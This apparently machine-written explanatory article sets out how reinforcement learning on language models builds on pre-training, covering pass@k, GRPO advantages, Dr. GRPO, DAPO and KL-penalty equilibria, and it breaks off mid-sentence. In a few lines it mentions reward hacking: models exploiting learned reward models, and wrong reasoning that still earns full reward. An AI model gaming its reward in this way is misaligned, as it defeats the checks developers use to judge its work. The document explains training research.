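# How reinforcement learning builds on pre-training in language models

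## What happens when a pre-trained language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule or a judge scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually go through this late in their training. Developers first train the model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then sample its answers to questions, check them and make the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this later training as the key driver behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long working before they give an answer. Because the model itself produces the answers that are scored, reinforcement learning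 has to start from what the model learned in pre-training.

### A probability for every possible answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-token vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the raw scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker.

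Repeating the step also gives a probability for a complete answer. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a sequence as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. For a question x and an answer y of N tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

A base model is a language model after pre-training and before any later training on solutions or rewards. Given a question, it defines a probability distribution over whole answers. Every string of tokens gets some probability, whether it is correct, wrong or gibberish, but any one long string gets very little. For example, a 500-token solution has less than a 1% chance of being sampled even if each of its tokens has probability 0.99. A question usually has a great many correct solutions, though, and their probabilities add up to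 the success rate p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct.

The success rate also depends on the sampling temperature, a number by which the sampling program can divide the raw scores before converting them to probabilities. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86 (the paper rounds this to 0.90), and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. Low temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, while high temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A value of p means little unless the temperature and prompt are also given.

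### The stages of training

Pre-training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. At each position in a very large body of text, it adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Baptista and colleagues show that this pulls the model's distribution towards the distribution of the text. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380 checkpoints with the six models of *K2-Horizon* (2026). Researchers can start reinforcement learning from a checkpoint to see how it affects a partly trained model.

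*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the usual order of the stages for a pair of fully open models. Pre-training covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues next-token training on 100 billion tokens of selected data, such as mathematics and code, and another 50 to 100 billion tokens extend the length of text the model can handle. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate written solutions, typically with the same objective as in pre-training but on a much smaller set of texts. Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers follows, and reinforcement learning is last. For the larger model, the stages up to the finished base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and the later stages took about nine days.

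Developers do not always follow the conventional order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 1.9 trillion. It then used reinforcement learning to produce five separate specialist models, merged their parameters into one model, and did supervised fine-tuning last. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero, one of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers call this "zero RL". It is the cleanest setting for studying what reinforcement learning itself contributes, because the model has not first been trained to imitate written solutions, which would shift its output distribution. Yue and colleagues use zero RL for mathematics, but they start from fine-tuned models for code and images, where zero RL tends to be unstable.

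### One round of reinforcement learning

Each round of training begins with a batch of questions. For each question, the training program samples several complete answers, called rollouts, from the current model. The rollouts for one question form a group, and the number of rollouts in it is the group size G. A checker then assigns each rollout a reward. When the reward is verifiable, the checker is a simple program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the submitted code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with higher rewards more probable and the others less probable. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the common algorithm, does this by comparing each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The next round samples answers from the updated model.

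DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each at temperature 1, which makes 512 answers per step and about 5.3 million in total. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to twice that. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the working and the answer in the required format. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The gain is very large, but roughly one attempt in six was already correct before the training took effect.

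Group sizes vary widely. The K2 team, which also sampled at temperature 1, used 8 rollouts per question for instruction following and 128 for tool use. In tool use, a rollout is a whole episode of the model's commands and the replies from outside software, and the update applies only to the tokens the model wrote.

No one shows the model a correct solution during this loop. Baptista and colleagues observe that pre-training and fine-tuning need samples from existing text and never require the model to generate anything, whereas reinforcement learning needs fresh samples from the model. If no sampled answer is correct, the checker has nothing to reward. The checker also evaluates only the result, so a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number receives the full reward.

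### Why the process cannot start from nothing

Reinforcement learning needs pre-training when answers are long, because an untrained model would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Such a model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so with V possible tokens, a particular answer of N tokens has probability of about V^(−N). Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, build their analysis on this quantity, in a simplified setting where each question has exactly one correct response. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so before training, their chance of producing a given ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁵⁴, and solutions to competition problems can run to thousands of tokens. Real questions allow many correct wordings, but these are still a tiny fraction of all the strings of that length.

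With a 0/1 reward, then, every rollout in every group would score 0, and the update would have no basis for favoring one answer over another. The problem arises because the answers are long and the only reward comes at the end. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a reward after each token, indicating whether the answer is correct so far, removes the exponential dependence on length. Such step-by-step rewards are hard to build for open-ended reasoning, and DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, saying that models find ways to exploit them.

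Classical reinforcement learning often starts from random parameters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out that classical reinforcement learning's best-known successes involved sequences of 250 to 3,000 actions, while a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 tokens. Learning over such long sequences is tractable for language models because pre-training has already moved most of the probability away from gibberish.

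### Success rate and pass@k

To say how much a base model can already do, researchers need a measure that registers rare successes as well as common ones. The standard choice is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

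and the score on a test set is the average over its questions. Take p = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 92%. A question that looks hopeless on a single try is nearly always within reach of a patient sampler with a reliable checker.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which its model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to those rates and to the example's 0.01 gives the following.

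| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 8% | 72% |

In practice nobody knows p, and estimating it takes some care. Drawing k answers once and noting whether any passes gives a very noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers per question (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

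pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. On average over repeated experiments the estimate equals the true value.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured rate c/n into the first formula instead gives a biased estimate, because the count c fluctuates and a count that is too low lowers the result more than a count that is too high raises it. With a true rate of 0.01, n = 200 and k = 100, this estimate averages about 55%, while the true pass@100 is 63%. Both formulas also assume that the n answers are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break this condition by counting the test cases of a single program as separate attempts.

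Two models with the same pass@1 can have different pass@k. Suppose one model has a success rate of 0.01 on each of two questions, and another has 0.02 on the first and zero on the second. Both score 1% on pass@1. On pass@256, the first scores 92% and the second about 50%, because the second model never gets the second question right, however many times it is sampled. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since more varied answers help when only one of them has to be right.

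### What the starting point decides

Clay and colleagues ran a small experiment that links a model's initial success rate to the outcome of training. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation, and measured how often each model did so before and after training. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to only 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training, and still did not produce it afterwards. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the quotation, so that it started at 43%, reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. Reciting a film line is very different from solving problems, but the task let the researchers measure the starting probability precisely and change it deliberately.

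Reinforcement learning can improve a model that is early in pre-training and still solves few problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, it raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18% in the successful runs. With other random seeds, training from such early checkpoints sometimes brought no improvement. Researchers also disagree about whether gains of this kind add solutions or only make existing ones more frequent. The dispute depends largely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, when k is large. Both the results and the dispute depend on which answers the model samples. If training can reinforce only answers that the model already produces,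 it is an open question how much pre-training decides in advance.

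## How does comparing a group of sampled answers make correct ones more likely?

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the model's expected reward, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. The critic is typically about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average reward in place of the prediction. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that in the large-sample limit GRPO does as well as an algorithm with a perfect critic.

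### The update step by step

Let y₁, …, y_G be the rollouts for a question x, and r₁, …, r_G their rewards. The training program computes the mean reward r̄ and the standard deviation s, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

The program then moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1/G) × [A₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + … + A_G ∇log π(y_G | x)]

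Here ∇log π(y | x) is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the combination of parameter changes that raises it fastest. Training moves the parameters along this gradient when the advantage is positive, which makes the answer more likely, and in the opposite direction when the advantage is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

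Using log-probabilities lets the program estimate the gradient of the success rate p from sampled answers. The program can't compute this gradient directly, because p is the summed probability of all correct answers and no program can list them all. But the gradient of π equals π × ∇log π, so the gradient of p is the average of r × ∇log π over answers sampled from the model. A group of rollouts gives an estimate of that average.

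Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples. A well-chosen number also makes the estimate less noisy. The group mean is not quite fixed, since each rollout contributes to it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate (the size of each step) offsets. Dividing by s, however, changes what the training optimizes.

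The last step is clipping. A program often makes several updates from one set of rollouts, and the model drifts away from the version that produced them. For each token, the program tracks the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. A rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to increases in a token's probability once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops contributing to decreases once the ratio falls below 1 − ε (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The value of ε is commonly 0.2. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per set of rollouts, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect.

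Clipping matters more in *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that makes 16 updates per set. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012, but it doesn't limit increases for a token at 0.9, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. DAPO raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability to give unlikely tokens more room. It also dropped the original GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

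### A group of eight answers

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero because there are three times as many wrong answers, each with an advantage a third as large in size. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes with an extra factor of G/(G − 1) under the root. The advantages are then +1.62 and −0.54.

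If only one answer in the group is correct, the mean is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the lone success has an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

A lone correct answer among failures gets an advantage of 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. A lone failure among correct answers gets the same number with a minus sign. For large groups, Mroueh gives the advantages in terms of the success rate p, as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. Each correct answer therefore counts for more than each wrong one when p is below one half, and for less when p is above it.

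If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, the group gives no reward signal. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the program would be dividing zero by zero. Some formulas, including the one in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), add a small constant to the denominator. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), implementations typically mask or skip such questions. Either way, the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

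### Disagreement sets the size of the update

Correct answers contribute more to the update in an evenly split group than in a group with a lone success, because there are more of them, even though each has a smaller advantage. One correct answer in eight has an advantage of 2.65 and contributes a total weight of 2.65/8 = 0.33. In an evenly split group, the four correct answers each have an advantage of 1 and together contribute 4/8 = 0.5.

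Bay and Yearick turn this into an exact formula, the group-standard-deviation identity. If k of the G answers are correct, with at least one right and one wrong, then

update = s × (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the wrong answers), where s = √(k(G − k))/G

To prove this, we add up the advantages. The k correct answers each have an advantage of (1 − k/G)/s, so their combined weight, divided by G, is k(G − k)/(G²s). This equals s, because k(G − k)/G² is s². The wrong answers have a combined weight of −s. If the program does not divide by the standard deviation s, the combined weights are s² and −s² instead.

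| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Multiplier with the division (s) | Multiplier without it (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The identity holds for any model and any group size if rewards are 0 or 1 and the update is the first on fresh rollouts, before clipping matters. It leaves out the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick describe s as the size of the update, which is true only if the difference between the two average gradients has length 1. In a real network this length varies from question to question, so two groups with the same s can change the model by different amounts.

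### How a success rate grows over many updates

The simplest model of training has one question and one adjustable number θ, called a logit, which sets the success rate through the logistic function σ:

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A logit of 0 gives p = 1/2, and p = 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. The gradient of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. In a large group without the division, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one has −p. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the expected push on θ:

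p × (1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−p) = p(1 − p)

Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the push from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). Both expressions peak at p = 1/2, so the push is strongest when the model gets the question right half the time. At p = 0.01, the push is 4% of its peak without the division and 20% with it.

Rare successes slow learning in another way too. When p is small, a given change in θ hardly moves it, because p changes by only p(1 − p) for each unit of θ. Multiplying this factor by the push gives the growth of the success rate:

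- without the division: dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²
- with the division: dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the second equation for the share of wrong answers, which falls as fast as p rises. Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Without the division, p takes roughly 1/p₀ units of time, plus a smaller logarithmic term, to rise from a starting rate p₀ to one half. With the division, it takes roughly 2/√p₀. The exact times are about 108 and 20 units from p₀ = 0.01, and about 1,013 and 63 from p₀ = 0.001.

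The learning rate can stretch or shrink either timescale, so the 108 and the 20 should not be compared directly. The cost of a worse start is independent of the learning rate. Beginning with a tenth of the success rate takes about nine times as long without the division but only about three times as long with it. Most of this time passes while p is still tiny:

| Rise in the success rate | Time without the division | Time with the division |
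|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 904.6 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 94.9 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 |

On an ordinary scale, the curve without the division looks flat for about 1,000 units, then rises from 10% to 90% in 27 units. Nothing about the model or the update rule changes when the rise begins. The success rate was growing all along, but its growth from 0.1% to 1% is too small to see on such a plot. The curve flattens again near the top, where getting from 99% to 99.9% takes as long as getting from 0.1% to 1%.

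Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, observed a curve of this shape in a real language model. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on programming puzzles in an invented language. The model had failed to solve these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and it made no progress when trained using plain GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which improved the model just enough to produce occasional full solutions, and went back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test, and then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

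### What the one-question model leaves out

The growth model would produce such a curve, but so would other mechanisms. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the language model discovering the key strategy for the whole family of puzzles. In a real network the questions share parameters, so progress on one can help with another, which the one-logit model cannot represent. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyze a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that learns to chain simple operations. A nearly random model trained only on long chains gets almost no gradient. If the training mix also contains shorter chains, learning these raises the success rate on slightly longer ones, which then begin to provide a useful gradient too.

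Huang and colleagues find that models advance steadily from easy questions to hard ones when each difficulty level is only a little harder than the one below it, while large gaps between levels produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. They saw the same contrast when they trained models on multiplication with different mixes of number lengths. A plateau in a training curve could therefore reflect a low starting success rate on the hard questions, a lack of questions of intermediate difficulty, or both.

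The details of the slow start also depend on how an update moves the model. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study an idealized rule that adjusts the probabilities of answers directly, with a penalty for straying from the previous version of the model. Under this rule, the success rate grows in proportion to p(1 − p) without the division. The climb to one half takes 6.9 units of time from 0.001 and 4.6 from 0.01, so a bad start adds little time. But at a success rate of 0.001, the program has to sample about a thousand answers for each success. When Heckel and colleagues account for this sampling, the slow start returns. Without the division, the climb takes about 1,005 units from 0.001 and 103 from 0.01, compared with 61 and 18 with it. These results are close to those of the one-logit model.

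In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave a more general proof that the signal fades when the rewards hardly vary. They showed that, for updates without the division, the expected gradient for a question approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, however poor the average reward is. They found many such questions in three of the seven datasets they tested. Brief supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the questions was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

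The growth equations also assume a perfect checker and very large groups. Rad and colleagues let the checker make mistakes, and find that the effect of training depends on how much more likely it is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the difference is positive, errors slow the growth but do not change the end result. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. In experiments on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell as this rule predicts. Bay and Yearick calculate that with p = 0.05 and groups of eight, the average push is 54% of its large-group value, since many groups contain no correct answer.

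### Dropping the division or the unanimous groups

Two widely used variants of GRPO change how the standard deviation, s, enters the update. The first, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It omits the division by s, on the grounds that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The weight is extra relative to Dr. GRPO, although the multiplier in the identity is still largest for an even split. For a question with p = 0.05, the push in a large group is 44% of its peak under GRPO and 19% under Dr. GRPO.

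The two algorithms therefore maximize different objectives, although both objectives are highest when the model solves every question every time. Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on one question counts as much as an improvement from 50% to 51% on another. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that, with 0/1 rewards and large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a question. On this scale, the first improvement counts about four times as much as the second.

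Bay and Yearick estimated the difference on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the total push under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. Problems with success rates between 40% and 60% account for 17.5% under GRPO and 22.8% under Dr. GRPO. The contrast is much smaller with groups of eight, because problems at the extremes often produce groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In a simulation, the extremes' share was 17.0% under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

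Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 200. Among wrong answers, this favors long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the lengthening of answers during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, partly results from this averaging. In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy.

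The second variant, DAPO, keeps the division by s but discards groups where s is zero. The program samples more questions than it needs and throws out those whose answers are all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this filter, more and more of the batch would be wasted as the model masters its training questions. In the DAPO team's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME problems, plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, including the higher clipping limit, raised this to 42%, and the filter raised it to 50%. The team added the filter last, so the eight-point gain measures its effect on top of the other changes and might not carry over to plain GRPO. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an open model for business use trained with a modified DAPO that still filters out questions whose answers all receive the same reward.

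| Algorithm | Use of the standard deviation s | Multiplier for a mixed group | Questions it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | divides by s | s | those near 50%, with more weight on very hard and very easy ones than Dr. GRPO gives |
| Dr. GRPO | no division | s² | those near 50%, more strongly |
| DAPO | divides by s, replaces groups where s = 0 | s | the same balance as GRPO, but every group in the batch counts |

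The last row depends on how the program replaces a discarded group. DAPO draws new questions, so a hard question gets no additional attempts. Bay and Yearick's simulation resampled the same question until its group contained both correct and incorrect answers, which shifts sampling towards the easiest and hardest questions. They simulated 6,000 questions, each with its own logit, for 150 steps. The quarter that was hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The resampling version of DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO partly reflects step size, since at equal learning rates GRPO's multiplier is always at least twice as large.

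Experiments with real language models show less of a difference. Heckel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. GRPO and RLOO, an algorithm that matches Dr. GRPO's treatment of rewards up to a constant, both leveled off at about 74%. Weightings that do not fade as p approaches zero reached about 80%. They update the model even when all the answers are wrong, by making the sampled failures less likely. This can backfire when nearly every group fails, because failures then dominate the updates. The researchers therefore turned off the updates from all-wrong groups for the first 50 to 100 steps when training a Llama model that began at 1.3% on grade-school mathematics. The choice of weighting made no notable difference in two further experiments, where the models had already gone through supervised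 fine-tuning and started at 30% to 40%.

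## Where does the rise in correct answers stop?

In the growth equations for a single question, the success rate keeps rising toward 100% if the checker is perfect and nothing opposes the reward. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty can stop the rise earlier by keeping the model close to a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. The success rate then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty cancel out.

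### The balance between reward and penalty

For one question, training with a penalty of weight β maximizes

average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y. KL is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. It grows as the current model puts more probability on answers the reference model rarely gives.

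At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Adding probability to answer y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1), so this rate must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in the same way, using a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1.

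With a 0/1 reward, every correct answer gets the factor exp(1/β) and every wrong answer the factor 1. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are therefore exp(1/β) times the reference model's odds. For β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, its odds are 1 to 99, and they rise to about 1.5 to 1, a success rate of 60%. A success rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

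| Penalty weight β | Factor on the odds | End from 10% | End from 1% | End from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rise stops at 60% because going further would add more to the penalty than to the average reward. At 60%, KL is 2.09, so the penalty is 0.42. Going on to 100% would add 0.40 to the average reward but 0.50 to the penalty. With β = 0.04, the penalty is too small to keep the rate of correct answers low, even if that rate starts at one in a million. However, the formula gives the best distribution, and from so low a start training may never sample the correct answers it needs to reach that distribution.

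Replacing the reference model with the current one partway through training can also move the balance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such resets in reasoning training to the observation that the penalty outgrows the reward after a certain number of steps. If training reaches the balance before each reset, the factors from each phase multiply. Two phases at β = 0.2 raise a 1% start to 60% and then to 99.6%, the same result as a single phase at β = 0.1.

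In real models, two questions with equal starting rates can end at very different rates, although the formula predicts equal ones. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its starting model on two AIME problems. The starting model had solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. Yang's explanation is that training may also sharpen the reference distribution, raising its probabilities to a power above one. The outcome would then depend on how the errors are spread, because sharpening raises the probability of a single common wrong answer and lowers that of errors scattered over many answers.

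### The fixed point of GRPO

GRPO's balance lies elsewhere, because it works with advantages instead of raw rewards. Subtracting the group mean still makes no difference, but dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and this gap changes as the model improves. Mroueh turns this into a recursion for the success rate pₙ after round n, starting from the reference model's rate p₀:

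pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + δ)))

Here δ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed point is a success rate that the recursion maps to itself. The exponent is positive at every success rate, so each round's odds exceed the reference model's odds, and any fixed point must lie above p₀. The square root is never much more than one half, so the factor multiplying the odds is at least about exp(2/β). With β = 0.2, that is about 22,000, compared with 148 without the division, and a model that starts at a 1% success rate ends above 99%. The same β therefore restrains the model much less in GRPO than in an algorithm that doesn't divide by the square root.

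With β = 2, far above usual values, and a starting success rate of 20%, the recursion gives 46.6%, 40.5% and 40.9%, then stays at about 40.9%. It overshoots at first because the gap between right and wrong answers is 2.5 at a success rate of 20% but only about 2 near 50%. The recursion does not always converge. With β = 5 and a start of 0.1%, it gives 35%, 0.15% and 14%, and keeps jumping. Mroueh proves convergence only for starts close enough to a fixed point, and only if β is above a threshold that depends on that point.

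The analysis leaves out clipping and uses exact success rates instead of group averages. It also assumes that each round finds the best of all possible distributions, whereas actual training takes a few gradient steps on a network that cannot represent every distribution. Mroueh shows that the final success rate stays near the fixed point if the total error from these approximations stays small.

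To test the theory, Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates that started at zero hardly moved, as predicted, but for any question the model had solved even once in 50 attempts, the recursion's fixed point is practically 100%. The measured rates moved towards these predictions and then stalled well short, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical error. The experiment is better evidence that success rates rise than it is for where they stop.

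GRPO programs also don't apply exactly the penalty these formulas assume. They estimate KL from sampled tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of putting this estimate into the objective gives a biased gradient. For one-token answers, it is the gradient of the KL in the other direction, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the current model's. Without the division by the standard deviation, the reward and the penalty then balance at a success rate of about 1 − β. At β = 0.2 that is 80%, whether the model starts at 1% or one in a million. In the paper's experiments, GRPO's version trained stably, but an unbiased version gave better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material.

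### Two routes to the same answer

Most questions have more than one correct solution. Suppose the reference model solves a question by a common route 9% of the time and by a rare route 1% of the time. The exact optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so with β = 0.2 they rise to 85% and 9.4%. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this a "reinforcement bias" because the common route gains 76 percentage points and the rare one gains 8, although the ratio between them stays at nine to one.

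Without a penalty, the objective doesn't determine how a model divides its probability among correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the average reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers. A model can therefore score the maximum by always giving the same correct answer or by spreading its probability evenly across all of them. The path of the updates determines which of these training produces.

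To follow that path, give each route its own logit, and give all the wrong answers together a third. The exact gradient for a route's logit is the route's probability times its advantage. Both routes have an advantage of 0.9 (without the division), so the pushes are 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The first logit gets nine times the push. Equal pushes would have preserved the nine-to-one ratio, so unequal ones widen it, and a wider ratio makes the next pushes more unequal still. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule: the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two pushes. Following the three logits through training gives these values:

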